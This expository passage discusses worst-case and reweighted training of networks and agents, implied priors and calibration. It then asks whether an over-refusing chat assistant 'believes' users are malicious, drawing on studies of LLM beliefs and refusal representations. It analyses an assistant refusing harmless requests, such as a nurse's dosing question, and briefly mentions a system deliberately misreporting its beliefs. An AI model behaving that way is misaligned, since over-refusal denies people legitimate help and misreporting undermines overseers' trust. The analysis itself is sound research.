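With standard settings, every network correctly classified at least 99 percent of the training examples in its worst group. On two of the three datasets, worst-case and ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy on the worst group of test examples, and Sagawa and colleagues conclude that worst-case training brings no improvement with these settings. On the third dataset, of birds, worst-case training reached 76.9 percent and ordinary training 60.0, although both networks classified every training photograph correctly. The difference presumably comes from the path that training took, since both networks were near the optimum of either objective.

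Once a penalty or early stopping rules out a perfect fit, the network has to give up some accuracy in one group to gain it in another, and the choice of objective matters a great deal. The penalty also changes which prior gives the same output as worst-case training. Suppose the trainer in the two-group example adds a penalty of 0.1 × q² to her loss. Her worst-case output is still 0.6, because moving away from it in either direction would raise the worst-group loss by more than it could reduce the penalty. A colleague who minimized average loss with the same penalty would need to give group B a weight of 0.66 to get the same output. With a penalty of 0.5 × q², the weight would have to be 0.9. Because the output is the same in every case, an observer could not tell from it which weight had been used.

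Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of fixed weights, while dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. They were uneasy about this result. If an engineer wants a class to count four times as much, it is odd for the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty to determine how much effect that weight has. *STaR-DRO* accepts the connection and advises engineers to tune the penalty as part of the robust method, making it stronger when there are more groups or the groups are smaller.

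When training stops early, the result depends on when it stops. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network to recognize four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it began to distinguish the rare digits from each other only at step 183. When they weighted each digit in inverse proportion to its frequency, the network had progressed evenly on all four by step 70.

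They explain the difference with a simplified model, in which how fast a network learns a distinction depends on how strongly the distinction appears in the weighted data. In this model, weights change the order in which the network learns the distinctions but not the solution it finally reaches. It learns them all at the same rate if the weights are inversely proportional to the *square root* of the frequencies. With frequencies of 10 to 1, each example of a rare digit then counts about 3.2 times as much as each example of a common one. Read as a prior, these weights give the two rare digits a combined probability of only 24 percent, although the network learns them as fast as the common ones.

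*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that training long enough on the unweighted loss can sometimes make up for the missing weights.

Weights can have a lasting effect if the engineer retrains only the last layer of a large network, which often has too few parameters to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best weight for this case. They assume two classes with normally distributed features, squared-error loss, and a rare class that supplies a share π of the data. Let δ be the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

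(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the weight that would make the classes count equally. The second depends on model size. The next table applies the formula to a class with 20 percent of the examples.

| Training examples per parameter | Best weight on the rare class | Rare class's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 56% |
| 5 | 7 | 64% |
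| 3 | 19 | 83% |

With 2.5 examples per parameter or fewer, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. In experiments on celebrity photographs, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that the best weight grew when they retrained the last layer on fewer examples. So the matching prior for the rare class can rise from 50 to 83 percent just because the engineer has less data per parameter, even if the classes and the goal stay the same.

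### When the weights change the stated probabilities

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a network that cannot separate its training data because the classes overlap. Suppose 5 percent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. A positive result is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17.

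Worst-case training under log loss gives a different answer. Because the test is equally informative about sick and healthy patients, the least favorable prior gives the two groups equal weight, so each sick patient counts 19 times as much as each healthy one. Sagawa and colleagues note that minimizing a weighted loss is the same as minimizing the expected loss under a distribution in which each example's probability is proportional to its original probability times its weight. Log loss is a proper score, so the network minimizes it by outputting the correct probabilities for this reweighted distribution. There, the odds that a patient is sick are even before the test and 4 to 1 after a positive result.

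| Test result | Share of patients | Frequency of the disease | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23% | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Negative | 77% | 0.013 | 0.20 |

This network is badly calibrated. Its average output is 0.34 in a population where 5 percent are sick. Among patients who test positive, its average log loss is 1.37, while an output of 0.17 would have given 0.46.

An engineer who knows the training weights can correct the output:

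corrected odds = output odds × (actual odds of the class) / (odds of the class under the training weights).

For a positive test this gives 4 × (1/19) / 1, or 4/19, which is the correct 0.17 again. In terms of probabilities, if the network outputs s and r is the ratio of the two class odds, the corrected probability is

rs / (rs + 1 − s).

The formula assumes that the test works the same way in the new population and that training came close to its optimum. If the weights had lost their effect and the network already gave the correct 0.17, the formula would wrongly change it to 0.01. Worst-case training also computes its own weights, so the engineer needs a record of them. When the groups combine a label with something else, as with birds and backgrounds, she needs a separate ratio for each background.

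Accuracy figures like those of Sagawa and colleagues do not show this kind of error, because accuracy depends only on whether the predicted label is right. A network could classify 91.4 percent of its worst group correctly and still output probabilities that are far too high for a rare class.

For some decisions the uncorrected output does no harm. If missing a sick patient is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy one, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 1/20. The correct probability, 0.17, is above 1/20, and the uncorrected output, 0.80, is above 1/2, so both lead her to treat. In general, comparing the weighted network's output with 1/2 gives the same decisions as comparing the correct probability with 1/20. The factor of 19 can therefore represent either a belief that the disease is common or a judgment that missing it is worse than overtreating, and the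 network's parameters are the same either way. The doctor goes wrong if she reads 0.80 as the probability of disease and then applies the 1/20 threshold, because that counts the harm of a missed case twice.

### Agents trained against a worst-case prior

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust an agent's *policy*, the rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far. If the engineer does not know which environment the agent will face, she can put a prior over environments and train for the best average performance. She can also look for the prior that makes the agent's task hardest. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) tried this in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* and concluded that it seemed feasible only for small problems.

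Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) score policies by regret in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, because an opponent who wanted to minimize the agent's reward could choose an environment where no action earns anything. All policies would do equally badly there, so the worst case would give no reason to prefer any of them. Every policy has zero regret in such an environment, since even an agent that knew it perfectly could not do better.

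In their first task, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and it discounts later rewards. The researchers searched for the worst prior among those that give each machine an independent Beta distribution. For two machines and a discount factor of 0.9, it was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both, which slightly favors payout chances near 0 or 1. With more machines or a higher discount factor, the worst prior's weight shifted toward 1/2. A more patient agent would therefore have to start with different beliefs about the machines, even though its patience is not evidence about them.

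Another task uses a finite set of randomly generated environments. The agent takes only five steps in each, so the best policy for any prior can be computed exactly. The algorithm picks a prior, finds the best policy for it, and uses that policy's regret in each environment to rule out a large part of the remaining priors. With two environments, two different policies are optimal under the worst-case prior, but the minimax policy is the particular mixture of them that has the same regret in both environments. As with the walker's coin toss, knowing the prior is not enough to determine the minimax policy.

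The researchers also generated five sets of 16 environments. They report that the minimax policy had much lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. A minimax policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the algorithm works and that optimizing for a uniform prior instead can lead to much higher worst-case regret.

The hardest task has infinitely many possible environments, each with five states and two actions, and the agent takes 1,000 steps. The researchers trained the policy and the prior together, much as in group-robust training. In each round, they sampled environments from the current prior, adjusted the policy to do better in them, and shifted the prior toward environments where regret was high. They then compared the resulting policy with one trained for the uniform prior and one trained for the final worst-case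 prior, testing all three on six distributions of environments, including a standard test environment called Chain. The jointly trained policy was the most robust overall, but in a problem this large the method does not guarantee a policy close to the true minimax policy.

An agent of this kind can retain more of its training prior than the constant output 0.6 does, because its policy depends on its history. If the policy is a best response to the prior, after any history possible under that prior it chooses actions that a Bayesian with the same prior could have chosen. It might abandon a slot machine after three losses because the updated prior then favors the other machine. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention research that trains networks with memory across many environments to produce this kind of behavior. The agent keeps a way of responding to evidence, while the prior itself, like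 the group weights, remains in the training program.

The 2023 paper proved that the minimax regret, the smallest achievable worst-case regret, equals the regret of the best policy under the worst prior. Its proof covered problems with finitely many environments, states and actions, and with known rewards. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to continuous states and actions, provided that the agent may randomize over policies, regret is bounded and changes continuously with the environment, and the set of environments is compact.

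Bongole and colleagues use this equality to bound minimax regret. They start from upper bounds on the average regret of *Thompson sampling*, a method in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment from its updated prior and acts as if it were the real one. A bound that holds for every prior also holds for the worst one, so by the equality it bounds the minimax regret too. The worst-case prior is a tool for the proof here, as it was for Wald, and nobody has to compute it or train an agent on it.

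## Whether robust-trained AI systems should be described as holding beliefs

Suppose a company trains a chat assistant to do well on the worst requests that users might send, and the assistant ends up refusing many harmless ones, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is dangerous. The nurse might complain that the assistant believes most users are malicious. An engineer might answer that the company trained it to avoid harmful answers more than needless refusals, and that it has no opinion about how many users are malicious.

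A small example shows how both descriptions can fit. Suppose 1 percent of requests are malicious. Suspicious wording occurs in 80 percent of malicious requests and 20 percent of harmless ones, and the assistant can judge only by the wording. Helping with a malicious request or declining a harmless one counts as a loss of 1. The rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss declines every suspiciously worded request and helps with all the others. Its expected loss is 0.2 for either kind of request, and about 96 percent of the requests it declines are harmless.

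If helping a malicious user and turning away a harmless one are equally bad, this rule is Bayes-optimal under any prior that puts the share of malicious requests between 20 and 80 percent. It is also Bayes-optimal under the true share of 1 percent if helping a malicious user is between about 25 and 396 times as bad as turning away a harmless one. An observer therefore cannot tell from the refusals alone whether the assistant overestimates the share of malicious requests or treats helping a malicious user as the much worse error.

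### Designer, training program and assistant

The designer can read the company's logs and, if asked, would say that 1 percent of requests are malicious. She chose the training objective and is responsible for the nurse's refusal, but she doesn't need to believe the matching prior. She would believe something like it only if she had a reason to, such as a forecast that many attackers will use the service after launch.

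The training program may store a weight for malicious requests, like the group weights of Sagawa and colleagues. This weight does not function as a credence about users, because it depends on how difficult the requests are, not on how common they are. The engineer also discards it before the first user arrives.

The assistant could still have acquired something that works like an opinion about its users, just as a network trained on reweighted patient data can overestimate the probability of a disease.

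Even "the assistant" can mean either the parameters that all conversations share or the system in one conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two language models reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A suspicion about the nurse might therefore exist in one conversation and not in another with the same model. A general opinion that most users are malicious would more plausibly belong to the shared parameters.

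### Belief as the best explanation of many choices

On the interpretive account, a system's beliefs are whatever best explains its choices. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later Savage, showed how to reconstruct a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to animals and machines. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates Dennett's view with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

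Smolin and Wilder quote a recent version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Describing a system as holding a belief requires more than finding a prior that reproduces one of its rules. If an assistant believed that most users were malicious, the belief should affect more than its refusals. It should also doubt a user who says she is a nurse, and predict many complaints of abuse when a manager asks how many moderators to hire. If it is wary only when deciding whether to refuse, attributing the belief to it doesn't help us predict anything else it does.

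Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs help predict language models' behavior in this way. They used three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per task, they gave a model 16 prompts. Some asked how likely an event was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number for each case, between 0 and 1, governs all 16 answers.

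For the most capable language models, this number predicted answers the researchers had held back. It put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

The result makes it reasonable to speak of beliefs in capable ordinary models, at least for such problems, but it doesn't favor the nurse's description. The statistical model gives each kind of decision its own threshold. An assistant that put the probability of malice at 4 percent and declined anything above 3 percent would be as predictable as one that put it at 60 percent and declined anything above 50. Smolin and Wilder can tell such cases apart because they use the stated probability to set the scale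 for the hidden number. The distinction between belief and caution therefore depends on whether the probability the assistant states is a good guide to the hidden number that governs its decisions.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested that assumption on four medical tasks. In one conversation they asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In another they gave it the same evidence and had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They ran 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, on GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

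If the model's stated probability contains everything it knows about the patient, also learning its decision should not help anyone predict whether the patient is ill. By a statistical test, it did help in all 16 combinations of task and system, though often only slightly. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15 percent for Llama. The average reductions of 5 percent for DeepSeek and 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were too uncertain to rule out no gain.

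In 9 of the 16 combinations, decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama on one task violated even the weakest version of the requirement that they do so. Stated probabilities are thus an imperfect but informative guide to what the better models do.

Even if a robust-trained assistant passed both checks, that would not settle the dispute. Yamin and colleagues allow for a wide class of nearly rational agents, including some that maximize their worst-case utility. They also point out that their tests would not detect a sufficiently sophisticated system that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

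### Why past behavior may not be enough

Bellot, Richens and Everitt prove that even if we know exactly how a system behaves in one setting, we may not be able to determine how it will behave in another. In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect patients in its usual setting. It will now treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

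The example includes two models of the body that the AI might have learned, and they agree on every outcome in the usual setting. But with the second drug, treatment 1 succeeds in 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 in 20 percent under one model, while treatment 1 succeeds in 40 percent and treatment 0 in 80 percent under the other. An observer who has only watched the AI in its usual setting cannot tell which treatment it will choose with the second drug.

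Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some choices in advance. This tends to be easier if the conditions of the new setting were common in the old one.

Suppose one assistant overestimates how many requests are malicious, and another treats helping a malicious user as a much worse error than refusing an honest one. Both refuse the same requests in ordinary use, but they can behave differently on other tasks. If the company asked them to estimate how many malicious requests the service receives, the first would give too high a figure, while the second could give the right one.

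### Belief as an internal state

On the representational account, a belief is an internal state that tracks the truth and that the system uses in a range of tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give reasons to look for such states in language models instead of relying on behavior. If a researcher lets a person choose which of two events will win her a dollar, her choice indicates which event she thinks is more likely. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect all of its internal activations.

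When Herrmann and Levinstein wrote, they could also say that language models' behavior was quite limited. That reason is weaker now that researchers collect thousands of decisions from a model in a single experiment.

They propose four criteria, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, the state should usually match the truth.
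- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and plants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it to produce its output.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a *probe* has detected. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model represents a sentence as true. One that other researchers had trained was highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60. The probe had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

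A researcher can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If someone alters the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the model was probably using that state.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion does not exclude the nurse's hypothesis from the start, even though it is false that most users are malicious. The criterion requires accuracy only on settled questions, where it helps to establish that a method reads beliefs at all. Researchers can then use the method to look for false beliefs. For example, an engineer could find a method that reliably reads the assistant's beliefs about ordinary facts, then apply it to claims about users.

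Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately over harmful requests it refused and harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which average the model's activations resembled when it wrongly refused harmless requests.

At the end of the user's own words, the model's representations of wrongly refused requests mostly resembled those of harmless requests. But just after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they resembled those of refused harmful requests. The model apparently represented these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

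The researchers also altered these states. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, where the correct answer was no. Pushing the activations at the first position toward the harmful average made the models more likely to answer yes, while pushing those at the second position toward refusal tended to leave the answer at no. This suggests that the models use the state that represents harm when they judge harm, which partly meets the use criterion.

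Refusals of this kind would be wrongly explained by a belief that the request is harmful. That supports the engineer's description of the assistant, but only by analogy, because Zhao and colleagues did not study models trained for the worst case. They also measured how a model represents a request, whereas the nurse's complaint is about how it regards users, and a harmless question can come from someone with bad intentions. The finding also does not show what share of requests a model would expect to be malicious, because resemblance to an average is not a probability.

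### Withholding belief altogether

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan has argued that a language model on its own doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Emily Bender and others add that a system trained on text alone has no connection between its words and the things they refer to, and no intention to communicate. On this view, the assistant maps wording to refusals without making any estimate of malice, correct or too high, and only the people who built it have opinions about users.

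Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses what a system is trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model that predicts text could likewise come to represent which sentences are true. They add that this is a hypothesis to investigate, and that if no internal state meets their criteria, describing the model as having beliefs would probably not be useful.

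Evidence about behavior is unlikely to persuade a committed sceptic. Smolin and Wilder concede that someone could accept all their results and still deny that a language model believes anything. But the sceptic can still ask a version of the nurse's question, whether the probabilities of malice that the assistant outputs are far too high. Those probabilities matter to anyone who uses them, whether or not we call them beliefs.

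On all three accounts, therefore, the refusals alone do not show that the system believes most users are malicious. An interpreter would look for suspicion in other tasks, a representationalist would look for an internal state, and a sceptic would not accept either as a belief.

### What good performance requires a system to learn

Some theorems connect a system's performance with what it must have learned about the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to that environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

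In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. They define a *world model* as estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They recover these probabilities by making the agent choose between goals it cannot achieve together. For example, a robot might choose between opening a sticking door at most 30 times in 100 pushes and opening it more than 30 times. If the robot is competent, its choice reveals whether the door is likely to open on more than 30 percent of pushes. Repeating this with other numbers narrows down the probability.

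Let P be the true probability of such a change and n the largest number of steps in the agent's goals. Suppose the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with up to 101 steps and 0.024 for goals with up to 1,001. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

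The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because their choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. An assistant that just helps or declines, one request at a time, is close to this case. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and doesn't randomize. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't meet these assumptions, although the estimates recovered from agents that randomize are worse.

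Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's. His theorem shows how to assign beliefs that fit a person's choices, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with how the world works. It might even be possible to assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues' method recovers how the environment actually behaves, because only an agent that had learned this could perform so well. They add that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains this information. It does not show that the agent plans with it, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

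A world model also differs from a prior over environments. The assistant might have learned how malicious users phrase their requests and what they could do with an answer. This knowledge of how the world works would be the same on a platform for hospital staff as on one full of criminals. A prior would give the probability that the assistant is on each platform.

Good performance does not reveal that prior. If an agent's regret is at most 0.01 in every environment, its average regret is at most 0.01 under *every* prior over them. An agent that does well everywhere is therefore nearly optimal both for someone who expects criminals and for someone who expects nurses. Richens and his colleagues use this assumption to recover a world model, but it leaves the prior almost entirely undetermined.

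Worst-case training does not guarantee such performance anyway, because the smallest achievable worst-case loss may still be large. In the two-group example, worst-case training selects a constant output of 0.6, which has a regret of 0.36 in group A and 0.16 in group B. A model that always outputs 0.6 has not learned to tell the groups apart.

### Holding the evidence fixed and changing the stakes

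A belief about a request should stay the same when only the consequences of a mistake change. Researchers could test the assistant for this by giving it the same suspiciously worded request in separate conversations and varying how bad they say each error would be. Suppose it declines whenever helping a malicious user would be at least k times as bad as turning away a harmless one, and helps otherwise. The implied probability that the request is malicious is then 1/(1 + k). This is 0.5 if the assistant switches when the two errors are equally bad, and 0.04, about the true figure in the example, if it switches at a ratio of 24.

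The researchers would then change the options, perhaps by letting the assistant ask what the information is for or pass the request to staff. These options could change what the assistant does, but its choices should still fit the same probability. The researchers would also need a task in which the assistant neither helps nor refuses anyone, such as sorting old requests into malicious and harmless, with a stated penalty for each mistake. Finally, they would ask the assistant for the probability directly.

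| Probability stated and implied by filing | Probability implied by refusals | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, whatever the stakes and options | The assistant overestimates malice |
| 0.04 | 0.5, whatever the stakes and options | It estimates malice correctly but gives extra weight, of about 25 to 1, to helping a malicious user |
| 0.04 | 0.04, whatever the stakes and options | It estimates malice correctly and uses the stated costs, so its usual refusals come from costs it assumes when nobody states any |
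| Any | Changes with the stakes or options | No single probability explains the refusals |
| Any | None, because it always declines | It follows a fixed rule about wording |

The first result would support the nurse, at least on the interpretive account, and the second would support the engineer. The nurse's case would be stronger if the probability also fell when the assistant learned that only hospital staff could use the service, since a belief should respond to evidence.

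If the assistant worked out a new worst-case rule for each stated cost, its behavior would change in a way that points to worst-case reasoning itself. Suppose helping a malicious user had a loss of 4 and turning away a harmless one a loss of 1. The assistant would decline all suspiciously worded requests and a random 37.5 percent of the others, which matches a prior under which half of all requests are malicious. If the loss of 4 rose to 25, it would decline 83 percent of the others, and the matching prior would fall to 14 percent. The assistant would seem to believe that fewer requests were malicious when helping malicious users did more harm.

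Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran a similar experiment on six small language models with ordinary training. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 datasets, such as the record of a student who might drop out. They first asked the models for a probability without mentioning a decision, then presented the same evidence with five pairs of costs and eight descriptions of the choice, for 16,000 prompts under each style of prompting.

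When the models had to answer without reasoning first, mentioning the costs shifted their stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Smolin and Wilder found a similar contrast between weak and strong models when they described the same decision as a threshold, a pair of costs or a bet. Weaker models often applied different standards depending on the description, while the strongest came close to following the instructions each time.

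Yamin and colleagues then trained the small models to repeat their original probabilities and choose accordingly. When this training used short answers, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shift was two to three times as large for unfamiliar subjects as for familiar ones, but unfamiliar descriptions of the choice hardly affected it.

Stated probabilities can move with the stakes even in models that never had worst-case training, so to test the assistant, researchers would need to compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on average loss. They should include unfamiliar subjects, since probabilities that are stable on familiar ones may not be stable elsewhere. They should also state both costs. When Yamin and colleagues left out a cost that the decision required, the untrained models usually failed to detect the omission unless they reasoned first or saw a worked example.

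Both groups of researchers mostly offered a choice between two actions, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of changing the options. The results show that the test is practical, but not how a robust-trained assistant would do on it, because neither group tested models trained for the worst case.

Even a well-run test could fail to separate the nurse's reading from the engineer's. If worst-case training had made the assistant treat every failure to spot malice as 25 times worse than a false alarm, the assistant would apply the same weighting in the filing task and in any bets. Its choices would look the same as those of an assistant that overestimated malice. Its stated probability might still be accurate, but someone would have to decide whether to trust the statement or the choices. An internal measurement like Zhao and colleagues' could help, if it showed whether the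 assistant represented the nurse's request as harmless when it turned her away.
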